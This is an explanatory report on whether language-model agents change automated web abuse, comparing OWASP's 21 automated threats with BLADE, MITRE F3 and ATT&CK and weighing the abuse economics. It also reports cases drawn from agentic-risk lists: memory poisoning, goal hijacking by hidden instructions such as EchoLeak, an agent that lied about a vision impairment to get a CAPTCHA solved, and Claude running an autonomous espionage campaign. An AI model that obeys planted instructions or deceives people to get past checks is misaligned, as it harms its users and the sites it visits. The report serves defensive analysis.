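# Language-model agents and the catalogues of automated web abuse

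## Automated web abuse and language-model agents

Automated web abuse is the use of software to misuse websites faster or more often than a person could by hand. Card thieves use it to find out which stolen card numbers still work, and resellers use it to buy up scarce goods. The programs that do this are bots, but the term covers any software that visits a site without a person operating it, and many bots are harmless. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that bots make up 30% to 50% of all web traffic. They list search-engine indexers, uptime monitors and accessibility checkers among the legitimate ones.

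Security teams have shared a vocabulary for harmful web automation since 2015. That year OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, named the abuses its volunteers had found in academic papers, company reports and news stories. OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications* calls these abuses automated threats, meaning harm done to a web application through automated actions. It lists 21, numbered OAT-001 to OAT-021.

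OWASP drew up its list before language-model agents appeared, when the bots on the web followed fixed instructions. An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the situation, chooses the next action and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. Whether it matters that agents work out their own steps depends on the abuse.

### A shop with nothing wrong with it

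A small online shop that sells running shoes might have a login page, a checkout, a customer review form, and a limited edition of a few hundred pairs going on sale on a Friday morning. All of it works as the developers intended.

An online shoe shop's login page shows whether a username and password match. A bot can try every pair on a list stolen from another site, and some will work because people reuse passwords. OWASP calls this credential stuffing (OAT-008). The checkout asks a bank to approve a card, so a thief with thousands of stolen card numbers can have a bot attempt a payment with each one to find out which still work (carding, OAT-001). The review form accepts text and a star rating from any account holder, so a rival who controls a few hundred accounts can post hundreds of one-star reviews of a good shoe. Two OWASP entries fit that case: spamming (OAT-017) for the planted text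 and skewing (OAT-016) for the shifted average.

During the Friday sale, the shop holds a pair of shoes in the basket for a few minutes while the customer finds a card. A bot can keep every pair in a basket without ever paying, so nobody else can buy them (denial of inventory, OAT-021). It can instead buy the shoes before any person has finished typing an address, and its owner resells them at a profit (scalping, OAT-005).

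None of this breaks the shop's software. OWASP describes such events as "misuse of inherent valid functionality", and its FAQ says that none of the named threats is a programming bug. CERT CVE's *Functionality Misuse*, an entry in a public dictionary of attack patterns called CAPEC, similarly describes an attacker who leaves the system unaltered but uses it in a way nobody intended, often by using it too much.

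Exploiting a flaw is different from credential stuffing. Suppose the developer of the review form forgot to keep customers' text separate from the commands that the shop sends to its database. An attacker could then write a "review" that makes the database return the customer list. This takes only one request, which no honest customer would ever send, and the developer can end the problem by correcting the code. A credential stuffer's request looks just like that of a customer who has mistyped a password. The harm comes from the number of requests and the purpose behind them, and the shop can't correct it in the code because the login page has to accept logins. The shop can limit how often someone may try to log in, or judge who is trying, but both measures inconvenience honest customers.

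The border isn't perfectly sharp, because OWASP's scope also includes scanning a site for weaknesses and design flaws such as discount codes short enough to guess. It excludes using a tool to exploit a single weakness once found. High volume can also make misuse harder to classify. OWASP notes that people often report heavy misuse as a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to knock the site offline, when the outage was a side effect of a bot doing something else.

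### Four questions for a defender

Threat modeling is the usual way to organise such worries. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes data-centric threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side. The best-known questions for threat modeling come from the security consultant Adam Shostack. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he has a team ask what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. He also warns against rewording the questions, since most rewordings lose something.

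His questions suit a team building a product. A narrower set is handier for going through a list of known abuses: what is the shop protecting, who might harm it, how, and what stops them? This is closer to *Your Security Plan*, a guide for lay readers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The guide starts with a house that has jewellery and passports in it and a list of people who might take them.

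In the Friday sale, the shop is protecting its customers' fair chance to buy a pair, and with it their goodwill. The shoes will sell either way, which is one reason some sellers put up with scalpers for longer than their customers would like. Resellers might harm customers' chances by buying faster, and under more names, than a person could. A limit of one pair per customer, a challenge such as a CAPTCHA puzzle, or a queue may stop them. The nuisance of writing and maintaining a bot for such a small shop may also deter them.

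An agent doesn't change what the shop has to lose, but it can change who is able to harm it, how they can do so, and which defenses work. People who never learned to program may become able to do harm. An agent that can read a page may succeed where the layout defeated a fixed program. A defense that worked only because the abuse was tedious stops working when a machine does the work.

EFF also distinguishes a threat from the risk that it will occur. In its example, any building might collapse, but the risk is far greater in San Francisco than in Stockholm because San Francisco has earthquakes. Similarly, a demonstration that an agent can abuse a review form establishes the threat, but finding out how often this happens takes different evidence.

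### Scripts and agents

A script is a bot that follows fixed instructions, such as opening an address, finding the button with a certain label, clicking it, typing some text and starting again. Scripts are fast and cost almost nothing to run, but they break easily. If a shop renames the button or adds a menu for shoe sizes, a script that relied on the old page fails until its author fixes it.

An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as "buy the limited edition in size 42", and reads the page to work out what to click. It can still use a renamed button if the new name makes sense. But a model has to run at every step, which takes time and money.

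Fayolle and colleagues classify bots by the technology they use. The simplest fetch a page's raw text and can't run the code that makes modern pages work. More advanced bots drive a real browser through scripted clicks and keystrokes. Web agents mostly use the same browser-driving software, but a language model decides what to do. An agent is therefore also a bot, though usage varies. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reserves "bot" for scripted programs, whose movements are mechanical and repetitive, and describes agents as having a distinct rhythm, pausing while the model computes and then acting. Older security documents, including OWASP's glossary, use the unrelated term "threat agent" for anything that can cause harm, including people.

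*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a browser agent as working in a loop. The agent reads the current state of the page, chooses the next step toward its goal, and carries out that step on the live page, which may load a new page, open a dialog or submit a form. It repeats this until it finishes the task, can't get any further, or decides to stop. The page can change after the agent reads it and before it acts, and this weakness is the paper's main subject. In the Friday sale, the last pair in size 42 might sell in that interval.

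*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) groups agents by how they perceive a web page. Some work from screenshots and choose a point to click, some read the page's underlying code, and some use the accessibility tree, a structured outline of the page that omits much of the visual styling.

A language-model agent works through three layers: the model, the harness, and the browser session that reaches the shop. The harness is the code that turns the model's reply into a click and returns the result to the model. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest for answering questions from live websites, and whose model "never touches the browser directly". At each step the model receives the task, a text history of what it has done, the five latest screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note about its last action. It replies with a thought and one action.

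Many things can go wrong in the harness, the code around the model. In an early version of Han's agent, every click landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates, so the model aimed at the right button and hit something else. Over four submissions, Han changed only the harness, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100, although scores on live sites vary from run to run. A test of a web agent therefore always measures the model and harness together, and a low score may be weak evidence of what the same model would do with a better harness.

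The layers also matter for defense, because different people control them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives the user's instructions and can refuse them or close the account. Whoever writes the harness can limit what the agent may do. Han's harness enforces a closed list of actions and a budget for several of them. An abuser who writes the harness has no reason to add such limits, and if they also run a downloadable model on a private machine, no developer sees the instructions. The shop receives only the session's network address, the browser's technical traits, and the sequence of clicks and form entries, not the instructions behind them.

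### Writing the tool or doing the job

Someone who wants to abuse the shoe shop can ask a language model to write a script beforehand or let an agent carry out the abuse itself. The model changes who can produce a script and how quickly, but the script is open to the same defenses as any other. An agent uses the model on every page, so its traffic is of a new kind, and the abuser pays for the model for as long as the abuse goes on.

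Evidence on whether attackers more often use models to write tools or to carry out attacks comes mostly from AI developers, and mostly concerns break-ins to computer networks rather than abuse of online shops. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used the model to develop tools, chiefly malware and custom scripts. Only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which requires decisions on the spot. One espionage group, by contrast, had turned the model into "an autonomous attack platform rather than a code-writing assistant".

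In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations described. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so the proportion doesn't show how common this is in ordinary misuse. The report uses "uplift" to mean what an abuser gains from AI compared with working without it, and measures it by speed, scale and depth.

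It also describes a mixture of the two methods. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware when they did. On the web, this would mean a cheap script doing the repetitive work and a model repairing it whenever the shop changes its pages. This would be a problem for a defender who relies on breaking scripts, since the abuser would pay for the model only occasionally.

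### The customer's agent

Most of what people ask agents to do is lawful, and a shop that treats every agent as an attacker will turn away customers. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) list research assistants, online shopping and accessibility tools among the uses. They argue that blanket blocking harms all of these because websites have no simple way to tell an agent what it may do. They divide agents into compliant ones, which would follow a site's rules if they could read them, and rule-breaking ones. They suspect that many are compliant but give no count.

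Many people use agents, and the number is rising fast. OpenAI's two agent products, Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for broader tasks, had 10 million users in July 2026, nearly double the number at the start of the month, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Chinese developer DeepSeek's agent platform reached 1.54 million daily users by early November, up from about 271,000 at the end of September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026).

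Those totals include programmers and office workers whose agents may never open a shop's page. Traffic measured at websites gives a better idea of what shops are dealing with. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that HUMAN Security, a firm that sells bot detection, traced 89% of the agent requests it counted in October 2026 to Meta and OpenAI, and that 85% of requests went to product and search pages. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb, however, have each reported only hundreds of transactions by agents, against millions overall, according to TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI agents* (2026). Such counts probably miss some agents, since one that works inside its user's own browser can pass for the user, but agents in late 2026 still seem to browse far more than they buy.

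On the Friday of the sale, an agent that buys one pair for a runner and an agent that buys one of two hundred pairs for a reseller may send the shop nearly identical clicks. The shop can therefore no longer decide whether to let a visitor in just by knowing that it is software. It is also unclear how much worse off agents make the shop, because credential stuffing, carding and scalping all flourished with scripts alone. For each threat OWASP has named, the question is whether an agent makes the abuse cheaper to carry out, makes possible something that scripts could not do, or changes little.

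## The existing catalogues of automated abuse

Several published catalogues name the ways people misuse computer systems. OWASP's list has an entry for each kind of harm a site owner might suffer, while most of the others have an entry for each step an attacker takes. An agent may reach the same result as a script by different steps, so the two kinds of catalogue won't necessarily become outdated in the same way.

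### OWASP's list of 21 threats

OWASP's volunteers settled the scope of their list in February 2015, then interviewed people who ran web applications and published version 1.0 that July. Site owners dealt with unwanted bots every day, but according to OWASP they had no agreed names for what the bots did, and many abuses went by a different name in each industry. Few of these abuses appeared on the usual lists of serious security problems, including OWASP's own Top Ten.

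Older dictionaries of attacks sorted them by method. CAPEC, which the US non-profit MITRE runs, groups attacks under mechanisms such as injection and abuse of functionality. OWASP found that its automated threats tended to fall under a few entries in CAPEC and in a similar classification called WASC. Scalping and fake reviews could therefore have ended up with much the same label, though they cause a shop different losses and need different remedies.

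OWASP's *Automated Threat* index gives a name and number to each threat, and the project's main page defines each in a line:

| Number | Threat | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| OAT-001 | Carding | Attempting many payments to find out which stolen cards still work |
| OAT-002 | Token cracking | Guessing coupon numbers, voucher codes or discount tokens in bulk |
| OAT-003 | Ad fraud | Faking clicks on web advertisements, or displaying them fraudulently |
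| OAT-004 | Fingerprinting | Finding out which supporting software, and which versions, a site runs |
| OAT-005 | Scalping | Getting scarce or preferred goods and services by unfair methods |
| OAT-006 | Expediting | Speeding up actions that are usually slow or tedious |
| OAT-007 | Credential cracking | Finding valid logins by trying different usernames and passwords |
| OAT-008 | Credential stuffing | Checking stolen username and password pairs through mass login attempts |
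| OAT-009 | CAPTCHA defeat | Solving tests that exist to keep out automation |
| OAT-010 | Card cracking | Finding a stolen card's missing dates or security code by trial and error |
| OAT-011 | Scraping | Collecting a site's content or other data for use elsewhere |
| OAT-012 | Cashing out | Buying goods or getting cash with stolen card or account data known to work |
| OAT-013 | Sniping | Making a bid or offer at the last minute |
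| OAT-014 | Vulnerability scanning | Crawling a site and feeding it unexpected input to find weaknesses |
| OAT-015 | Denial of service | Targeting a site's servers, or individual accounts, to make the service unavailable |
| OAT-016 | Skewing | Repeating clicks, page requests or form submissions to change a metric |
| OAT-017 | Spamming | Adding malicious or questionable information to content, databases or messages |
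| OAT-018 | Footprinting | Exploring a site to learn its parts and properties |
| OAT-019 | Account creation | Opening many accounts for later misuse |
| OAT-020 | Account aggregation | Collecting several accounts in one intermediary application that acts on their behalf |
| OAT-021 | Denial of inventory | Using up stock without ever completing a purchase |

OWASP numbered the threats at random and often lists them alphabetically so that nobody reads them as a ranking. The list has no figures for how common each threat is. In a project briefing, OWASP (2015) warned that the business risk differs from item to item and asked readers to send in data on frequency. Some entries are easy to confuse, such as fingerprinting (identifying a site's software) and footprinting (mapping the site itself), so in December 2016 the project released a chart to help site owners tell them apart.

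OWASP leaves out any attack that someone could carry out without the web. A thief who phones a shop's help desk and talks a clerk into resetting a password is out of scope, even if a machine places the calls. Its other exclusion is the use of tools to exploit single flaws, so the list may cover only part of an attack. If a bot checks ten thousand shops for an outdated checkout plugin, the checking is vulnerability scanning (OAT-014), but running ready-made attack code against the plugin has no OAT number. OWASP excluded this kind of exploitation because other people had already published a great deal about such flaws and largely agreed on the terms. An agent could find a flaw and write the code to exploit it in one visit, and the list would cover only the search for the flaw.

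OWASP illustrates a possible use of the list with an invented retailer that hires another firm to build its website. The contract requires the payment pages to resist carding and card cracking, and to work with the retailer's existing system against cashing out. Buyer and supplier can agree on these terms because each entry names a result that both would recognise, whatever product the supplier uses. F5's *Bots, Fraud, and the OWASP Automated Threats Project (Overview)* calls the handbook that accompanies the list a "de facto industry standard". F5 sells defences against bots, but it has no obvious reason to overstate the importance of a free list.

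The handbook changes slowly. Version 1.2 dates from around the end of 2017, and the project's leaders, Colin Watson and Tin Zaw, announced version 1.3 on 12 March 2026. The new version still lists 21 threats, in no particular order. In the notice for a talk in June, Zaw (2026) said that version 2.0 was under way, that agents are "automated by nature", and that the project wanted to understand how their traffic affects web applications. He asked the audience to contribute.

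OWASP defines expediting as speeding up slow and tedious actions, which is what many people want a shopping agent to do. An assistant that logs in to its owner's accounts and acts in them comes close to account aggregation, another existing definition. Neither customer is necessarily doing anything wrong, because OWASP counts an event as a threat only if it departs from accepted behaviour and has an undesirable effect. A shop that admits customers' agents therefore has to decide which behaviour it accepts, including what counts as "unfair" under the definition of scalping.

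### Catalogues of attackers' steps

MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a database of how intruders behave once they have chosen an organisation to break into. It groups techniques, the ways attackers do things, under tactics, the short-term goals they serve. Credential stuffing appears in both ATT&CK and OWASP's list. OWASP treats it as a complete threat to a login page, whereas in ATT&CK it is one way to get hold of an account. The more important steps usually come afterwards, when the intruder uses the account to reach other machines.

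CAPEC is a catalogue of attack patterns, each a general description of one method of attack. It extends well beyond websites, with top-level categories that include hardware, supply chains and physical security. It is useful to a developer who wants to know how a certain kind of attack works. ATT&CK is more useful to someone who has found signs of an intruder and wants to know what the intruder may do next.

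Neither catalogue suits a shop with a scalping problem very well. Netacea, a security firm that sells bot management, built one for such cases in 2021 and called it BLADE, for Business Logic Attack Definition. *Business Logic Attacks and the BLADE Framework*, by Gracey-McMinn, Jones and Barnett, defines a business-logic attack as the misuse of a site that works as intended, as opposed to a technical attack on code, systems or networks. According to the paper, attempts to apply ATT&CK to such attacks "routinely fail" because ATT&CK assumes that the attacker is exploiting the system. Pennington, a representative of ATT&CK, told SC Media that some activity is out of scope for ATT&CK and that others may be able to fill the gaps.

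Gracey-McMinn and colleagues also find OWASP's list too coarse. It names kinds of attack but doesn't break them into stages, so a defender who knows scalpers are at work can't use it to tell what they did earlier or will do next. To identify the stages, Netacea's researchers examined data from past attacks, consulted experts, and got into the online forums and group chats where bot users talk.

Netacea's *Phases* divides an attack into six phases: resource development, reconnaissance, defence bypass, attack execution, actions on the objective, and post-attack. An attack can skip phases or return to earlier ones, as when a bot meets a CAPTCHA at the checkout and has to go back to defence bypass. Netacea's *Tactics* lists 24 activities under these phases. One is "spinning", which means holding items in a basket until a buyer turns up or for some sustained period, and which OWASP would call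 denial of inventory. Netacea uses "tactic" differently from MITRE. Spinning is a way of doing something, so in ATT&CK it would more likely be a technique.

Netacea argues that the stages help a defender choose where to interrupt an attack, and that recognising a method is better than recognising a tool. An attacker can switch network addresses in moments, but changing the methodology is "a much bigger lift", Gracey-McMinn told SC Media. This is plausible for scripts, because someone has to work out a new approach and then program it. Changing methods would be easier with an agent that can look for another approach when its first attempt fails. How much easier is unknown, and Gracey-McMinn and colleagues give no figures even for the benefits they report from testing BLADE.

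### MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework

MITRE moved closer to addressing the shop's problems on 9 April 2026, when its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research consortium whose members include large banks, launched the Fight Fraud Framework (F3). According to *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026), the problem is that a bank's fraud analysts and cybersecurity staff see different parts of what a thief does and use different vocabularies.

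MITRE modelled F3 on ATT&CK and kept ATT&CK's identifiers wherever an existing tactic or technique applied. Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)*, set out four design principles for deciding what gets in:

1. The institution must see the effects of a technique during the fraud. A step that leaves no trace there gives the institution nothing to detect or learn from.
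2. The incident must include at least one digital method, such as phishing, malware or unauthorised access. A forged paper cheque alone doesn't qualify.
3. A technique must describe what the fraudster does. It can't be a person, a group or a tool, though it may be a way of using one.
4. Where fraudsters do the same thing in different ways, the variants become sub-techniques of a single technique. "Create Fake Materials", for example, covers both fake documents and fake websites.

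F3 has seven tactics. Reconnaissance is gathering information, resource development is acquiring what the fraud will need, initial access is getting a foothold, and defense evasion is avoiding detection. Positioning is collecting or altering data after gaining access to prepare for the fraud, perhaps by changing an account's settings. Execution is making the fraudulent transaction or running the malicious code that causes it. Monetization is turning the proceeds into usable money. The tactics are goals, so a given fraud may not involve all of them.

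Positioning and monetization are the two F3 tactics that ATT&CK lacks. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a fraud succeeds only if the thief, after getting in, can move the value and extract it. Phases with the same names already appeared in a framework from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share threat information, and F3 draws on that framework. F3's other sources include a taxonomy of retail fraud from the US National Retail Federation.

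A fraud catalogue that borrows from an intrusion catalogue has to keep up with changes to it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that ATT&CK version 19 split Defense Evasion, a tactic F3 had just adopted, into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

The initial release concentrates on fraud as banks see it. In one of its worked examples, MITRE describes criminals who fake a phone number, win the victim's trust, and persuade the victim to send money through the payment service Zelle. F3 has a technique for each step. Some of the steps would be familiar to retailers, but the criminals are not misusing a web application in OWASP's sense. MITRE (2026) says it will extend F3 beyond banking, and retail bodies were among the contributors from the start.

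### One theft in three catalogues

Suppose a thief takes over customers' accounts on the Friday of the shoe sale, uses the saved cards to buy limited-edition pairs, and resells them. An analyst would record this abuse differently under OWASP, BLADE and F3.

| What happens | OWASP | BLADE | F3 tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gets a list of stolen usernames and passwords | No entry | Credential Acquisition (TAC-02) | Resource development |
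| A bot watches the product page for the start of the sale | Part of scalping (OAT-005) | Specific Target (TAC-06) | Reconnaissance |
| The bot disguises where its visits come from | No entry | Proxying (TAC-10) | Defense evasion |
| The bot tries the passwords at the login page | Credential stuffing (OAT-008) | Account Takeover (TAC-13) | Initial access |
| The thief changes the delivery address in each account | No entry | Part of Account Takeover (TAC-13) | Positioning |
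| The bot buys the shoes with the saved cards | Cashing out (OAT-012) and scalping (OAT-005) | Stock Purchase (TAC-15) and Payment Detail Abuse (TAC-19) | Execution |
| The thief resells the shoes | No entry | Sale (TAC-24) | Monetization |

OWASP's catalogue classifies the incident under three numbered threats. The shop's manager can see from these what went wrong, and the shop can count them, compare them with last year's or cite them in a contract. The classification doesn't record the order of events, and it leaves out two of the thief's preparations because they didn't misuse any function of the site.

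BLADE keeps the steps of an attack in order, so the shop can look for an earlier point to step in. A good candidate is the stage when bots are waiting for a product to appear. Gracey-McMinn and colleagues say these bots often generate more than 80 times the traffic of a person refreshing a page, so a shop may be able to notice them before anyone has lost anything.

F3 puts the address change under a separate heading, positioning, and a shop that watched for it could hold the order before the payment went through. But no single institution sees the whole theft. The customer's bank sees a card payment to a shoe shop and, some days later, a complaint. The logins and the new address are in the shop's records. Filling in the F3 column would require the shop and the bank to share what they know. MITRE designed F3 to make this kind of cooperation easier, though the first version is for teams within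 and between banks.

F3 would cover almost nothing an ordinary scalper does, because someone who buys forty pairs under forty names with their own money looks to the bank like a legitimate customer. OWASP lists scalping as OAT-005, and BLADE's Invoice Abuse (TAC-22) covers the use of false names and addresses to get round a limit per person. F3 would not cover planted one-star reviews at all, because they involve no payment that a bank could see. BLADE would record them as Fake Interaction (TAC-14).

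### Lists of what can go wrong with an agent

OWASP has also published two documents about agents, and their titles could mislead a shop into thinking they had replaced the 2015 list. *Agentic AI* (OWASP, 2025) lists 17 threats for "builders and defenders of agentic applications". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks. Both are mainly for organisations that run agents and worry about what might happen to them.

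Memory poisoning is a typical entry. An agent may store information between sessions, and an attacker who can plant something false there can influence what the agent does later. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker inserts a wrong refund policy into a memory that customer-service agents share. The agents follow it, and the company loses money. Another common concern is goal hijacking, in which text that an agent reads, such as a hidden instruction in a document, replaces the user's task. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts could make an AI assistant leak data.

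These documents would be useful to the shoe shop if it put its own agent on the help desk. They would be little use for Friday's sale, when the shop's problem is what other people's agents do to its stock. MITRE's ATLAS has a similar focus. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a knowledge base of the ways attackers target AI systems.

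The separation isn't complete, because one case belongs on both sides. Under "misaligned and deceptive behaviors", *Agentic AI* describes an agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. The agent's developer has an agent that lied, but for the website this is CAPTCHA defeat (OAT-009), and would be even if the agent had honestly paid someone to solve it.

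HUMAN Security makes a broader argument for overlap. It notes that companies that never build an agent still receive visits from them, and that a hijacked agent's traffic can look legitimate. Suppose a runner's shopping agent reads a malicious page on its way to the shop and orders ten pairs of shoes instead of one. The runner is the victim of goal hijacking, while the shop sees a known customer making an unusual purchase. HUMAN Security sells bot detection, so it benefits when website owners worry about this, but the mechanism is real. The shop therefore has a reason to know about lists of agent risks, though it has no new kind of harm to record, because the result is still an unwanted order.

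### The missing identifier

Even if the agentic lists are mostly about something else, the older catalogues may lack something that matters when the attacker uses an agent. Anthropic has argued this about ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 actions by the banned accounts in their study to version 18 of ATT&CK, and every action fitted somewhere. They still argue that ATT&CK misses what sets the most dangerous users apart, which is that a model links the stages of their attacks, decides what to do next, and acts without waiting for a person. ATT&CK had identifiers for the separate actions but none for this way of combining them.

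One example is an espionage group that used Claude to break into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude surveyed targets, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines, decided what data to collect, and took it out. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in November 2025.

The campaign scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, but an analyst could not have picked it out using only the accounts' lists of ATT&CK techniques. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median for accounts in the study was 16 techniques. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk had a comparable profile, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques.

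Part of this contrast comes from how Anthropic built its scale, which adds together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the impact. A campaign that the model largely carried out will score highly on contribution almost by definition. The gap between 100 and an ordinary technique count is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, but the example is still valid because the break-ins don't depend on the scale.

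Another, older explanation for the ordinary count is that a list of techniques has never captured how well an attacker combines them. A disciplined team of human spies and a clumsy one might use the same 30 techniques, and ATT&CK has no identifier for the difference in discipline. Guru and colleagues respond that skill used to be scarce, so defenders could assume that anyone able to run a long, coordinated attack was an expert. That assumption fails if unskilled people can get the coordination from a model.

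An identifier would also help response teams compare incidents. OWASP imagines national emergency response teams labelling incidents with OAT numbers for this purpose, but they can't do this for autonomous attacks if the list has no number for them. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might change, and it proposed categories that would cut across the existing techniques.

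ATT&CK has changed since version 18. SCYTHE, a security company, reports that version 19 includes techniques called "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services". Judging by their names, both concern the use of AI for a single step. SCYTHE also explains that MITRE adds techniques only after somebody has observed attackers using them, so ATT&CK will always trail new methods somewhat. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce more "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in version 20, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The gap that Anthropic described may therefore already be smaller.

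It is much less clear that OWASP's list has the same gap. If an agent replaced the bot in the shoe theft, none of the OAT numbers would change, because the passwords would still be stolen, the accounts taken over and the shoes gone. The definition of credential stuffing covers mass login attempts and their purpose but doesn't mention what makes the attempts. The step-based catalogues mostly take the same approach. Gracey-McMinn and colleagues note that a person or a bot may carry out any given action in BLADE. Bergeron and colleagues expect F3's tactics to stay fairly constant because fraudsters' goals are unlikely to change.

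Bergeron and colleagues also offer a useful test for when a catalogue needs a new entry. If a new behaviour isn't conceptually different in how people carry it out or defend against it, it probably belongs under an existing technique. Autonomous chaining arguably passes this test in network intrusions, where defenders have relied on attackers needing time to look around and decide what to do next. An attack without those pauses requires a faster response. Credential stuffing software already runs without such pauses, and using a model would not make the number of logins per minute more alarming.

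An agent that moves between threats could be hard to record with OWASP's list. Suppose one agent fails at the login page, tries guessing discount codes, and then opens new accounts to claim a first-purchase offer. The shop would record credential stuffing, token cracking and account creation, perhaps on three different days, and the three OAT numbers wouldn't show that the events were linked. The shop could fix this without a twenty-second threat by keeping the OAT numbers for what happened and adding a separate note on who or what did it and whether the events belong together. This is close to Anthropic's idea of categories that cut across techniques.

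The shop would often have to leave part of that note blank. It doesn't see an agent's instructions, so it may be unable to tell whether an agent or a person changed plans.

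## How to judge whether agents change a threat

A shop can use an OAT number to classify an incident by what happened. To judge whether agents have made that kind of incident more dangerous, the shop has to compare what an abuser can do with an agent to the most they could do without one, using scripts, hired people or both.

The comparison can lead to three verdicts. Agents make a threat *cheaper* if the abuse was already profitable and an agent lets abusers do it with less money or skill. They make it *newly feasible* if nobody could profit from it before, because scripts failed at it and people cost too much. The threat is *little changed* if scripts or people already do the work as cheaply as an agent would, or if abusers lack something that an agent can't supply, such as a way to turn stolen goods into cash.

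A threat can be newly feasible without being a new kind of harm, since people could always have done most such abuses by hand, at a loss. The verdict can also differ between two cases under the same OAT number. Scalpers' scripts already beat human buyers to a famous shoe release at a large chain, so an agent may add little there. But an agent might make it worth a scalper's time to target a hundred small shops, each with its own checkout and too few pairs to justify its own script.

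Either of the more serious verdicts requires working out how much an agent's attempt cost and how a script or a person would have done on the same task.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic measures uplift by speed (how soon the abuser gets a result), scale (how many targets one abuser can handle) and depth (how far the abuser gets with each target). In one of Anthropic's cases, data thieves went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Other thieves gained depth by using the model to make sense of obscure systems.

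Uplift matters only where the abuser lacked something. Extra speed does not help a credential stuffer, whose scripts are already fast, but someone planting believable reviews of forty different shoes may gain from more depth in each review. More automation also does not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes, a human directed every step.

### The abuser's arithmetic

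Most automated abuse is a business, so an agent's effect should show up in the profit. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the condition that an attacker's average gain must exceed the cost. The average covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Written out for a whole campaign, this becomes:

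profit = N × (p × v − c) − F

N is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed, v the value of each success, c the cost of each attempt, and F the fixed cost of getting started. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for break-ins, where the fixed cost is finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it.

Two examples with invented numbers show how the formula works, with F set to zero in both. In the first, which is bulk work, an abuser tries 1,000,000 stolen logins, 0.1% of them open an account, and each opened account is worth $2. In the second, which needs judgment, a swindler researches 1,000 small firms and sends each a false payment request tailored to it, and 1% of the firms pay $200 each.

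| Job | Done by | Cost per attempt | Profit | Profit after a $0.002 charge per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | Script | $0.0001 | $1,900 | −$100 |
| Bulk | Agent | $0.02 | −$18,000 | −$20,000 |
| Judgment | Human labour | $5 | −$3,000 | −$3,002 |
| Judgment | Agent | $0.20 | $1,800 | $1,798 |

An average login attempt brings in a fifth of a cent, so an agent that costs two cents per attempt loses money on nearly every one, and the bulk job is rated "little changed". An average payment request brings in $2, which is too little to pay a person to read for a quarter of an hour but ten times what the agent costs, so the judgment job is newly feasible.

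Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Phishing emails and viruses are scalable, but attacks that take effort for each target are not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of pets' names. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Agents lower the cost of the effort each target takes, but they don't make such attacks scalable in Herley's sense, because 2,000 targets still cost about twice as much as 1,000.

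Setting F to zero leaves out another way AI can help with bulk work. Suppose a programmer would charge $3,000 to write the login script. The bulk job would then lose $1,100, and the abuser would leave the site alone. If a model writes the script for $50, the job earns $1,850, even though no agent visits the site. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about software with few users. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly ignored small programs. A small shoe shop has some of the same protection, and a model that writes scripts can weaken it.

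### Charging for each attempt

The last column of the table adds a defense that costs the abuser a fifth of a cent per attempt. The charge could be a short computation instead of money, which the visitor's device has to finish before the login page responds. Herley suggests extending the idea of a small charge from spam to other mass attacks, and notes that any cost that rises with each attempt stops an attack from being scalable.

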